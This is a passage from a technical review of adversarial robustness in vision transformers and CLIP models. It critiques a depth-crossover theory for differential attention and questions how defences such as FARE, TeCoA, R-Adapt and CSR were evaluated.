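$$\|\Delta^{(d)}\|\le\alpha^{(d)}L_{\mathrm{DA}}^{(d)}\,\|\Delta^{(d-1)}\|$$

where Δ⁽⁰⁾ is the attacker's change to the image. They assume that ordinary attention has no such cancellation. Writing α, L_DA and L_base for the geometric means across layers, they get these limits for a stack of D layers:

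$$\text{differential: }(\alpha L_{\mathrm{DA}})^D\qquad\qquad\text{ordinary: }(L_{\mathrm{base}})^D$$

They then state that if L_DA is larger than L_base and α is below 1, the two limits are equal at some depth D*. Differential attention would be more fragile below that depth and more robust above it.

This doesn't follow. The ratio of the two limits is

$$\left(\frac{\alpha L_{\mathrm{DA}}}{L_{\mathrm{base}}}\right)^{D}$$

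which equals 1 at a positive depth only if the fraction in brackets is 1. In that case the limits are equal at every depth. Otherwise the same model has the lower limit at every depth. Suppose L_base is 2 and L_DA is 2.5. If α is 0.7, the differential model has a factor of 1.75 per layer and is ahead from the first layer on. If α is 0.9, its factor is 2.25 and it never catches up.

A crossover could still happen if the averages changed with depth. They might, since each depth requires training a new model, but the published argument treats them as constants.

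Letting the cancellation begin at the second layer repairs the argument. The differential limit is then α^(D−1) L_DA^D, because the first layer magnifies the change without cancelling any of it. With r = L_DA/L_base, the limits meet at

$$D^*=\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln\alpha+\ln r}$$

provided that r is above 1 and αr is below 1. With α = 0.7 and r = 1.25, this gives a crossover at about 2.7 layers. The table shows the differential limit divided by the ordinary one for these values.

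| Layers | Published formula | Cancellation from the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The repaired crossover depends strongly on α. If r stays at 1.25, raising α from 0.7 to 0.75 moves the crossover to about 4.5 layers, and raising it to 0.79 moves it to about 19. At 0.8 or above there is no crossover. If r were 1.8, meaning each differential layer was 1.8 times as sensitive as an ordinary one, α would have to be below 0.56 for a crossover to exist.

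Takahashi and colleagues assume that α is below 1 but don't measure it. They call α an "emergent factor" that depends on λ, on the activations in each layer and on training. Without a measured value, the repaired theory allows a crossover at any depth, or none at all.

### Problems with the cancellation factor

Like the amplification factor for a single layer, L_DA already accounts for the cancellation from the subtraction, so multiplying it by α counts that cancellation twice. If a layer's Lipschitz constant is 2, some small change grows by a factor of 2 or nearly 2, which contradicts the limit of 1.4 that an α of 0.7 would imply. Takahashi and colleagues describe α as an average reduction, which may suit ordinary noise but not a deliberate attack.

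A reduction is easier to justify from the second layer on, because the attacker controls the image directly but controls the input to later layers only through the earlier ones. The change that reaches the second layer may therefore not be the one that this layer magnifies most. This partly justifies the repaired formula, but it applies equally to ordinary attention, so it gives no reason to expect an advantage for DiffViT.

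To multiply layers together, the formula also needs a constant for how strongly each layer's output tokens respond to its input tokens. That constant depends on the value vectors, the residual connection around attention and the MLP that follows, whereas the single-layer theory describes how an attention map responds to the image. A more direct test would run a real attack, record the change that reaches each layer and calculate how much of it the subtraction removes.

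### Results with 1 to 12 layers

Takahashi and colleagues trained small ViTs and DiffViTs with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 attention layers and attacked them with PGD and AutoAttack. At a budget of 1/255, attacks succeeded most often against the single-layer DiffViT and less often against DiffViTs with more layers. DiffViTs with one or two layers were fragile, while success rates against deeper ones fell below those against ordinary ViTs. At 4/255, success rates were high against both kinds of model. Takahashi and colleagues report that the trends with depth persisted in their random-restart tests.

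The result at 1/255 is more convincing because PGD and AutoAttack agree. If the deeper DiffViTs had merely produced gradients that PGD couldn't follow, Square Attack might have exposed the problem.

The repaired formula with α = 0.7 and r = 1.25 gives a similar pattern. This is very weak evidence for the proposed mechanism because many other pairs of values also put the crossover between two and four layers. Success rates alone don't show whether the deeper DiffViTs became less sensitive or gained larger margins.

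The Carlini–Wagner attack needed larger changes to reach a 100% success rate on deeper DiffViTs. A single unusually resistant image can raise the change required for 100% success, even if the typical image is no better protected. The median size of the smallest successful change would be a better summary. A comparison with ordinary ViTs of the same depths would also help, because a similar increase there would suggest that depth itself was responsible.

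### Why a gain at 1/255 can disappear at 4/255

Takahashi and colleagues write that the protection from stacking layers fades at larger budgets. A simpler possibility is that the protection remains but no longer shows in the success rate. Suppose five images need the following changes, in colour steps, before a model misclassifies them. A second model misclassifies each image only after a change 1.6 times as large.

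| Model | Smallest successful changes | Success at 1/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5, 2.4 | 60% | 100% |
| Second | 0.64, 1.12, 1.44, 2.4, 3.84 | 20% | 100% |

The second model is better protected by the same factor at every attack budget, but a budget of 4/255 is enough to fool both models on every image. ViT-B/16's lead over ResNet-50 also shrank as the budget grew, from about 23 points at 0.3/255 to two points at 1/255, in tests by Benz and colleagues.

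*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that the ranking of classifiers can depend on the attack budget, and recommends plotting robustness across a range of budgets. Such curves take a lot of computation because they require a good estimate of the smallest successful change to every image. The Carlini–Wagner attack already produces such estimates under ℓ2. Plotting their full distribution for each depth would show whether deep DiffViTs gain protection on most images or only a few.

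The cancellation could also weaken as the change to the image grows. The gradients in the theory describe how the maps respond at the unaltered image, and two maps that respond alike there may respond differently further away. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far such gradient-based predictions hold for the outputs of image encoders. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs by increasing amounts and recorded the smallest change at which the actual response differed from the prediction by more than 10% in magnitude or direction.

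For random changes, the gradient's prediction of the output failed at a median size of 0.05 colour steps (root mean square) for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.12 to 0.16 for three encoders trained on labelled images, including ViT-S/16. For changes in the direction each encoder was most sensitive to, the prediction for CLIP and ViT-S/16 typically failed at or below 0.0066 steps, the smallest size tested. Beyond that point, the output moved less than the gradient predicted.

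An attack that changes every colour value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 has a root mean square of one step, far outside these ranges. Takahashi and colleagues' assumption that first-order effects dominate up to 8/255 is therefore doubtful. If their small models behave like these encoders, both 1/255 and 4/255 are too large for the linear theory, so a change from linear to nonlinear behaviour between the two budgets can't explain the different results. But the measurements cover whole encoders on full-size photographs, and attention maps in a small DiffViT may stay close to linear at larger budgets.

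Szymkowiak and colleagues found that doubling the depth of untrained ResNets for CIFAR-10 roughly halved the range over which the prediction held. After training, the range was almost the same at every depth. They tested this only on convolutional networks.

### Measurements that don't support the depth theory

Takahashi and colleagues found that attention maps became less steady in deeper DiffViTs, as the local Lipschitz estimate, averaged over all layers, rose with the number of layers. One might expect the opposite if stacked layers cancel more and more of a disturbance.

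This makes the proposed explanation harder to defend, though the model could still be more robust if the margins or the rest of the network made up for the more sensitive maps. If each layer's sensitivity relative to ordinary attention rose from 1.25 in a shallow model to 1.6 in a deep one, the limits would cross only if α fell below 0.625. The estimates measure how far a map moves when the image changes, so a later layer's estimate already includes what the earlier layers did to the disturbance. Multiplying the estimates together would therefore count the early layers repeatedly.

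The results on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class collection of 64 × 64 images, are harder to interpret. Takahashi and colleagues cite them as showing the same trend as their depth experiments, but they don't give the number of layers with the results, and their default was a single layer. These are the PGD success rates:

| Attack | DiffViT | ViT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 0.5/255 | 23.6% | 18.7% | +5.0 |
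| Whole image, 1/255 | 28.2% | 23.1% | +5.1 |
| Whole image, 2/255 | 38.7% | 38.6% | +0.1 |
| Whole image, 4/255 | 63.2% | 64.9% | −1.7 |
| Patch 2 pixels wide | 18.3% | 15.0% | +3.4 |
| Patch 4 pixels wide | 45.6% | 40.7% | +4.8 |
| Patch 8 pixels wide | 64.7% | 61.4% | +3.3 |

DiffViT's greater vulnerability at 0.5/255 and 1/255 fits the single-layer theory if these models had one layer, but then it tells us nothing about stacking. If they had many layers, it conflicts with the claim that stacking protects DiffViT at small budgets. Either way, one pair of models isn't enough to show how robustness changes with depth.

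Saturation can't explain why the gap between the two models closed at 2/255, because both still kept their original prediction on more than 60% of images. The success rates are also strangely low for undefended models. An attack at 1/255 changed a single-layer DiffViT's prediction on 85% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 28% here. A weak attack could produce these low rates and could also affect the order of the two models, so the test is worth repeating with AutoAttack.

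Running all five depths on Tiny ImageNet would show whether deeper DiffViTs overtake ordinary ViTs there too.

### How changes grow through ordinary transformers

Takahashi and colleagues' comparison also assumes that ordinary attention passes disturbances from layer to layer without cancelling any of them. Several groups have tracked disturbances through undefended networks, and their measurements suggest that the process is more complicated.

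Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, altered 500 images so that a ViT-B's final class token for each one nearly matched that of a different image. They then measured the cosine similarity between the clean and altered versions at every layer. The two versions stayed very similar in the first three layers, diverged gradually over the next six, and diverged sharply in the last three.

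In the middle layers, the divergence appeared mainly in the small network that follows attention. In the last three layers, it was also strong in the attention output. The clean and altered images' tokens stayed more similar after each layer added its input back in. Islam and colleagues also identified the most important 2% of neurons for each image. In the late layers, 60–70% of the altered image's most important neurons were not among the clean image's, but this share fell steeply at the end of the network.

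Part of this pattern comes from the attack itself, which was designed to change the final class token and so could succeed only if the last layers diverged. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of tokens, so the results don't give a magnification factor for each layer.

Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026) came closer to measuring one in *Later Is Better*, though they used random changes instead of attacks. In DeiT-S, they changed every patch token after a chosen layer by 10% of its length in a random direction and measured the relative change in the final class token. On clean images, the class token changed by an average of 6.0% when they made the change in one of the first four layers and 2.5% when they made it in one of the last four.

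They explain the difference by the number of layers left to magnify the disturbance. A later disturbance also has fewer chances to reach the class token. They left that token untouched, so the disturbance could reach it only through attention, and a change to the patch tokens after the last layer can't reach it at all. In the early case, a 10% disturbance of the patches changed the class token by only 6%, so the network as a whole damped it. Attention averages over many tokens, and independent random changes partly cancel in an average even without subtracting maps, so it is hard to justify giving a cancellation factor to differential attention alone.

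The network was more sensitive to disturbances in its early layers when images were already degraded. With strong noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, the same 10% disturbance in the early layers changed the class token by 7.4% to 9.2%, while the effect of late disturbances fell slightly. If a strong attack also makes the early layers amplify disturbances more, protection that works at a small budget could weaken at a larger one. Cha and colleagues didn't test attacked images, and their corruptions are much more visible than a change of 4/255.

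An average factor per layer may also describe attack growth poorly. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared clean and attacked images across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For each step from one layer to the next, it divided the squared size of the change after the step by its squared size before, adjusting for the number of values in each layer. About 88% of attacked images had at least one step with more growth than harmless alterations normally cause, compared with 4% of harmlessly altered images. On average, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all ratios.

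That share seems more extreme than it is, because squaring exaggerates large steps. If one of 12 steps magnifies a change five times and the others leave its size alone, the squared ratios are 25 and eleven 1s, and the largest makes up 69% of the total. Even so, that one step causes all the growth. Making it less sensitive would help much more than adding layers that each cancel a little of the change, and a geometric mean over all the layers would not show which step is weak.

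### Skipping layers during training

Another approach, stochastic depth, tries to reduce the growth of disturbances by randomly skipping layers during training. A skipped layer passes its input on unchanged, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025) skip deeper layers more often, arguing that these contribute most to a network's sensitivity. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ViT-Tiny, a 12-layer transformer, at a budget of 8/255. The sensitivity column gives the average change in the output divided by the size of a small change to the image.

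| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack without APGD-CE | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 91.00% | 30.4% | 28.5% | 0.0111 |
| Skipping rises linearly to 10% | 89.27% | 26.0% | 24.1% | 0.0153 |
| New schedule | 90.88% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 0.0119 |

The new schedule raised accuracy under attack by nearly three points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It didn't lower the measured sensitivity, though, so the results don't support the proposed explanation. The linear schedule lowered accuracy under every attack in Nayal and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it improved robustness.

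Their derivation also has a mistake. If a layer with constant ℓ is skipped with probability p, its average constant is (1 − p)ℓ + p. They simplify this to 1 − p + pℓ, which swaps the two probabilities. For ℓ = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the correct average is 1.45, but their formula gives 1.05. Taken literally, it implies that skipping a layer more often makes the network more sensitive.

The schedule they describe is

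$$p(l)=1-0.7^{\,l/12}$$

for layer l. This gives skipping probabilities of about 3% in the first layer, 16% in the sixth and 30% in the twelfth, but they list 2.5%, 4.3% and 9.9%. Neither set of numbers explains why computation per image fell by 75%, since the formula skips only about 17% of layers on average. If the model also skipped layers at random during the attacks, the changing gradients could have made it look more robust than it was.

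The model trained without skipping also has suspiciously high accuracy. It kept 28.5% at 8/255, although Nayal and colleagues mention no adversarial training. Even with a penalty on sensitivity, the CIFAR-10 models of Yudin and colleagues kept at most 4.38% under AutoAttack at the smaller budget of 2/255. Until someone repeats the experiment with every layer active during the attack, the three-point gain is weak evidence that skipping deep layers makes a transformer more robust.

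## Which layers carry robustness in defended CLIP models, and what the defences cost

Adversarial fine-tuning, which further trains a pretrained model on attacked images, makes CLIP much harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, especially those unlike the fine-tuning set. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie and colleagues argue that most of the robustness comes from the first layers, and that changing only those layers avoids most of this loss of accuracy. They probably computed their attacks on undefended CLIP, judging by how little damage the attacks did to defended models.

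### Fine-tuning on attacked images

Adversarial fine-tuning tries to solve a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

The inner maximum is an attack. For each training image x_i with label y_i, it searches for the change δ_i within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images, which adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss. Each adjustment changes the model, so the attack has to run again at every training step. With ten-step PGD, that takes about eleven passes through the network per image instead of one.

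The two best-known methods for CLIP change only the image encoder and differ in their loss. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) uses class labels. It compares the attacked image with the prompts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and applies the usual classification loss. FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels or prompts. Its loss for an image x is

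$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

where φ is the encoder in training and φ_Org is the original one. FARE thus trains the encoder to give an attacked image the vector that original CLIP gave the unaltered image.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two weaknesses in TeCoA. It tunes the encoder to a fixed list of prompts, which can distort how the encoder handles everything else. Its loss also depends only on the direction of the image vector, so the vector's length can drift. This matters for chatbots such as LLaVA, which use the vectors without normalising them.

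FARE addresses both problems by keeping image vectors close to the originals. If fine-tuning moves an image's vector by a distance d, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2d/‖φ_Org(x)‖. For a vector of length 10 that moves by 0.1, the limit is 0.02. At worst, similarities of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.24 with "cat" would both become 0.26.

### What TeCoA and FARE cost

According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original TeCoA used two-step PGD at 1/255 for ten epochs. Schlarmann and colleagues got better results with ten-step PGD for two epochs, and they trained both methods that way on ImageNet. This took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP itself. They tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using two attacks from AutoAttack (APGD-CE and targeted APGD-DLR) with 100 steps each.

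| Fine-tuning | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, other datasets | 2/255, other datasets | 4/255, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA at 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE at 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA at 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE at 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Training with labels made the TeCoA model more accurate on ImageNet, but it became less accurate on the other datasets. Accuracy at identifying car models fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA at 2/255, but only to 70.5% with FARE. On EuroSAT's satellite images, both methods cut the original 62.6% accuracy by more than half.

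FARE's main advantage is clean accuracy. Among the models trained at 4/255, an attack at that budget made about 47% of FARE's correct answers wrong, and 41% of TeCoA's. FARE still had slightly higher robust accuracy because it had more correct answers before the attack.

Schlarmann and colleagues also put the defended encoders into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the chatbot. Without an attack, the CIDEr score for COCO captions fell from 115.5 to 109.9 with FARE at 2/255 and to 102.4 with FARE at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the score was 3.1 without a defence, 31.0 with FARE at 2/255 and 40.9 with FARE at 4/255, so attacks still made the defended chatbots' captions much worse.

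The defences protected LLaVA much better when the attacker wanted it to produce one particular sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. With 10,000 steps at 2/255, this attack succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder and in none against the defended encoders. At 4/255, it succeeded in 2.0% of attempts against FARE trained at 2/255 and in none against FARE trained at 4/255.

### Newer methods and evaluations

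Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) compared seven fine-tuning methods in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They trained a separate CLIP ViT-B/32 for each budget and attacked it at the same budget with the two AutoAttack components that Schlarmann and colleagues used, running each for 20 steps. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over 16 datasets. TRAG is their own method. The undefended model had 65.6% clean accuracy.

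| Training and test budget | TeCoA | FARE | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3% / 38.4% | 61.9% / 38.7% | 63.7% / 44.4% |
| 2/255 | 49.2% / 26.3% | 57.1% / 29.3% | 59.6% / 35.1% |
| 3/255 | 42.9% / 18.9% | 52.5% / 22.8% | 56.4% / 28.1% |
| 4/255 | 37.5% / 14.0% | 47.7% / 17.9% | 54.6% / 22.2% |

Even with the newest method, an attack at 4/255 overturned about 59% of the correct answers. Larger models did better. At 2/255, ViT-L/14 with FARE had 69.1% clean accuracy and 45.0% robust accuracy, so the attack overturned about 35% of its correct answers, compared with 49% on ViT-B/32.

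TRAG starts from a limitation of FARE, which penalises every movement of the image vector equally. A movement at right angles to all relevant text vectors doesn't change any similarity, so preventing it achieves little. If Δr is the movement of the image vector, scaled to length 1, TRAG's penalty is

$$\Delta r^{\top}M_x\,\Delta r$$

where the matrix M_x gives some directions more weight than others. To find these directions, Cui and colleagues made small changes to the numerical inputs for the ImageNet class names and calculated how the text encoder's output moved. TRAG penalises movement most in the directions where the text output moved most, and favours class names that resemble the image. It combines this penalty with TeCoA's classification loss.

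The results support the idea that direction matters. Under attack, TRAG's image vectors ended up further from the originals than FARE's (average squared distance 0.271 versus 0.194), yet TRAG kept more of original CLIP's correct answers (46.3% versus 39.7%).

The averages slightly overstate TRAG's performance because they include ImageNet, on which it trained with labels and gained nine points of clean accuracy. Without ImageNet, its clean accuracy at 2/255 is about 58.8%, seven points below the undefended model instead of six, and its lead over FARE is 1.7 points instead of 2.5.

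The images and attack used in training can affect robustness more than the choice of method. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-B/32 on Tiny ImageNet with two-step PGD at 1/255. Under AutoAttack at that budget, TeCoA kept 28.7% accuracy and FARE kept 2.3%. Cui and colleagues' FARE model, trained on full ImageNet, kept 38.7% at the same budget. The test datasets and attacks differed somewhat, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 36-point gap. FARE seems to need a stronger attack or more varied images during training.

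Lu and colleagues also found that undefended CLIP was often more confident in its answers on attacked images than on clean ones. Their method, UCAT, trains the model to keep its overall confidence and the relative scores of the possible answers the same on both. UCAT had 54.2% accuracy on clean images, ten points higher than TeCoA, and 30.6% under AutoAttack, two points higher.

### Swapping layers between models

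To find where the robustness lies, Nie and colleagues replaced the parts of standard CLIP one after another, from the front of the network, with the matching parts of a FARE model. After each swap they measured accuracy on Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, under APGD at 4/255. Standard CLIP scored 0%. Replacing only the patch embedding, the step that turns patches into tokens, raised accuracy to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention step in the first block raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. The pattern was the same on four other general datasets, and when the replacement parts came from a TeCoA model.

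Replacing more of CLIP's original deep layers with FARE's lowered both clean and robust accuracy on data unlike the fine-tuning set, such as Flowers102 and datasets of food and car models. Nie and colleagues conclude that the deep layers overfit ImageNet during fine-tuning.

They also compared the models without attacking them. The output of the defended models' first block did not resemble the output of any layer in standard CLIP. The output of standard CLIP's first block was most similar to the outputs of the defended models' third to sixth blocks, as if fine-tuning had moved the early processing a few layers later.

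FARE's patch embedding partly works as a low-pass filter. The embedding multiplies each patch by small learned patterns, and a Fourier transform shows that FARE's patterns respond more strongly than CLIP's to low frequencies and more weakly to high ones. This change makes sense as a defence because attacks on CLIP do most of their damage through medium and fine detail, which the filter weakens before it reaches the first block.

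The experiment always swapped early layers first, so any robustness that several layers could have supplied was attributed to the early ones. Swapping the deepest layers first would test whether FARE's deep layers give any protection by themselves.

### R-Adapt

Nie and colleagues used these findings to design R-Adapt, which leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged and adds two components near the input. One is a Gaussian filter that weakens fine detail. It multiplies each frequency at distance D from the lowest by

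$$\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2D_0^2}\right)$$

where D₀ is usually 40. A frequency at distance 40 keeps about 61% of its strength, and one at distance 80 keeps about 14%.

The other component is a fixed matrix A, which they call the anchor. R-Adapt mixes it into the output h of the first attention step:

$$\hat h=\alpha A+\beta h$$

This imitates the defended models, whose first attention step gives nearly the same output for every image. The simplest version uses standard CLIP's response to a plain white image as the anchor and needs no training. A second version takes the anchor from a FARE or TeCoA model's response to the white image and sets β to 0. The first attention step then gives the same output for every image, so the image reaches later layers only through the residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output. The third version, R-Adapt⁺, learns the anchor from 2,000 attacked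 ImageNet images.

These are the reported averages over 16 datasets, with the attack being APGD-CE:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, CLIP's own anchor | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, FARE's anchor | 64.5% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 57.2% |

If these figures held against attacks on the complete defended model, R-Adapt⁺ would nearly remove the trade-off. It would lose less than three points of clean accuracy and be more robust than FARE, while using 640 times fewer training images. Both the filter and the anchor seem to matter. On Caltech256, robust accuracy was 57.5% with the filter alone, 44.2% with the anchor alone and 82.5% with both.

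### Attacks that barely hurt the defended models

A white-box test of R-Adapt must compute gradients through the filter and the anchor, and a white-box test of FARE must use FARE's own weights. Nie and colleagues don't state in the paper or its appendix which model they used to compute the gradients. A comparison with Schlarmann and colleagues suggests it was standard CLIP. All four defended models in the table were trained at 4/255 and are probably ViT-L/14.

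| Model and evaluation | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, Schlarmann and colleagues | 54.2% | – | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| TeCoA, Nie and colleagues | 49.6% | 48.8% | 48.7% | 48.2% |
| FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues | 61.1% | – | 45.9% | 32.4% |
| FARE, Nie and colleagues | 56.2% | 54.6% | 53.3% | 52.8% |

In Nie and colleagues' test, the attack at 4/255 overturned only about 3% of TeCoA's correct answers, compared with 41% in Schlarmann and colleagues' earlier test. The two tests used partly different datasets, and Schlarmann and colleagues added a second attack, APGD-DLR. But FARE still had 54.2% accuracy when Nie and colleagues ran a DLR attack separately.

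A larger budget should also do more damage to a fixed model. Lu and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on a TeCoA model using COCO photographs, which can have several correct labels. The model's mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the correct labels, fell from 46.3% on clean images to 37.3% at 1/255, 27.9% at 2/255 and 17.6% at 4/255. Nie and colleagues also reported results for a TeCoA model under an attack they called Carlini–Wagner, but its accuracy barely changed across the same budgets, at 48.7%, 48.8% and 48.7%.

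The type of attack made little difference either. At 4/255, six attacks left FARE with between 52.8% and 54.8%, although they had given very different results on undefended CLIP.

The same contrast appears in retrieval. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 with FARE on captioned images and tested it on Flickr30k. The model ranked a correct caption first for 78.7% of clean images and 52.5% of images attacked at 2/255. Nie and colleagues' FARE model scored 78.3% on clean images and 77.8% on attacked ones.

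One would expect results this flat if the attack images had been made for a different model. Schlarmann and colleagues tested that case. They altered COCO photographs at 4/255 to fool LLaVA with its original encoder, which lowered its CIDEr score to 3.1. LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 105.3 on the same photographs, compared with 40.9 under attacks computed on the defended system itself.

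The training of R-Adapt⁺ raises a related concern. Its published objective has no inner maximum:

$$\min_A\ \mathbb{E}_{(x_{\mathrm{adv}},\,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}};A),\,y)\right]$$

The attacked images x_adv come from a small ready-made set. For the chatbot Qwen3-VL, Nie and colleagues describe generating these images before fitting the anchor to them. An anchor trained this way may learn to undo only those attacks, and an attacker can look for new ones with the anchor in place.

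If the attacks came from standard CLIP, R-Adapt's robust accuracies are only upper limits. Some of the protection could still be real, because an attack confined to low frequencies needs a much larger budget. But filtering can seem much more effective than it is, as JPEG compression did in Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests until they adapted the attack to it.

The layer-swapping result would also need a new interpretation. A jump from 0% to 55.0% would show that the attack images depended on CLIP's original patch embedding and became less effective when it was replaced, but not that the new embedding resists attacks designed for it. Recomputing the attack after every swap would show whether it does, and should be easy because each hybrid is an ordinary network with usable gradients. The losses of clean accuracy from swapping deep layers and the changes in the patch embedding don't depend on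 any attack, so they remain good evidence that fine-tuning the deep layers reduces clean accuracy and that the first layer learns to suppress fine detail.

### Defences that alter the image before classification

Test-time defences leave the model unchanged and try to repair each image, or adjust the prompts, when it arrives. Test-Time Counterattack (TTC) uses the observation that an attacked image's vector is unusually stable when someone adds random noise to the image. If TTC detects such stability, it changes the image so as to move the vector as far as possible from where it was. Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR), by Nie and colleagues, also gives the vector somewhere to go:

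1. CSR blurs the image with a low-pass filter and compares the vectors of the blurred and unblurred versions. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, it leaves the image alone.
2. Otherwise it takes three gradient steps, changing colour values by up to 4/255, to raise the quantity below. Here x is the incoming image, x_low is its blurred version, δ is CSR's correction and λ is a weight.
3. It classifies the version with the highest value.

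$$\mathrm{sim}(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_{\mathrm{low}}))-\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x+\delta),\,f(x))$$

Nie and colleagues tested several defences on CLIP ViT-B/16. The averages at 4/255 below are calculated from their results for four groups of datasets. R-TPT adjusts the text prompt for each image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, 1/255 | APGD, 4/255 | Time per attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0% | 3 ms |
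| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 0.3% | 35 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 30% | 176 ms |
| CSR | 62.9% | 58.1% | 52% | 26 ms |

TTC's failure at 4/255 is convincing whichever model supplied the gradients, because an attack that ignored TTC could only improve by taking it into account. CSR's success is much less certain because Nie and colleagues report no attack designed to get past both the similarity check and the correction.

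Some of CSR's results can't come from a worst-case attack. Accuracy on aircraft models was 22.7% on clean images and 31.2% on images attacked at 1/255. On SUN397, a set of scene images, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 66.3%. An attacker who knew about the defence could leave the images unaltered, so a worst-case attack can't raise accuracy above its clean level.

A likely explanation is that the attacked image carries information about the correct label, because the attacker has to use that label to push the image away from the prompt for its true class. CSR then pushes the image away from its attacked position, which tends to move it back towards the true class, even if CLIP would have misclassified the original. Nie and colleagues similarly suggest that attacked images contain information about the direction of the decision boundary.

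An attacker could try to get past CSR by keeping the blurred and unblurred vectors similar, so that the correction never starts. The CSR paper's own tests show that changes that survive blurring are a serious weakness. When an attack adjusted the colours of the whole image, CSR kept only 3.7% accuracy, barely more than undefended CLIP, compared with 57.3% against a 32 × 32-pixel patch.

CSR also raised LLaVA's captioning accuracy from 21.3% to 64.3% under an attack at 16/255. Nie and colleagues computed this attack on a standard CLIP encoder, so the test measures protection against an attacker who doesn't account for CSR. That may describe many real attackers, but the result isn't comparable with white-box tests of fine-tuned models.

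Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a stricter test in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*. Their defence, CLBP, keeps CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains small added networks on attacked images. These networks use the text vectors to adjust how the image encoder processes the picture, then use the resulting image vector to adjust the text prompts. The attacker has access to every component and attacks the full system:

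$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{CLBP}(x+\delta),\,y)$$

Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, CLBP kept 58.4% accuracy on ImageNet, down from 66.0% on clean images. TTC kept 38.4%, TeCoA 18.9% and FARE 14.0%. The attack formula covers only CLBP, so it's unclear whether the attack on TTC also accounted for TTC's countermeasure. If it didn't, TTC's lead over the fine-tuned models, TeCoA and FARE, may reflect an easier attack.

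CLBP's own result needs a longer attack too. The method combines predictions from 32 randomly altered copies of each image, and this randomness can make gradients unreliable over only ten steps. Liu and colleagues also prove that an attack δ moves the final image vector by at most

$$\frac{L_x}{1-q}\,\|\delta\|$$

where q measures how much one round of adjustments magnifies an existing difference, and L_x measures how strongly the image encoder reacts to a change in the image. They estimate q at about 0.0001, so repeating the adjustments adds almost nothing to the disturbance. But the limit is then almost exactly L_x‖δ‖, and it guarantees little if the encoder itself is very sensitive.

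## Does sharper focus cost robustness?

Differential attention is meant to sharpen a model's focus, and in most of Takahashi and colleagues' tests it made attacks more successful. Concentrating attention on very few tokens may reduce robustness, but the evidence doesn't support extending this to all selective attention, since focusing on the right object seems compatible with robustness.

### What "focus" can mean

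Selective attention can mean attention concentrated on a few tokens, wherever they are, or attention on the object the model has to recognise, however many tokens the object covers. In a picture of a dog, a head that puts all its weight on one patch of sky is much more concentrated than a head that spreads its weight evenly over the dog's 60 patches, but only the second head attends to the dog. "Selectivity" can also describe single units in a network that respond to only one class, which doesn't require attention.

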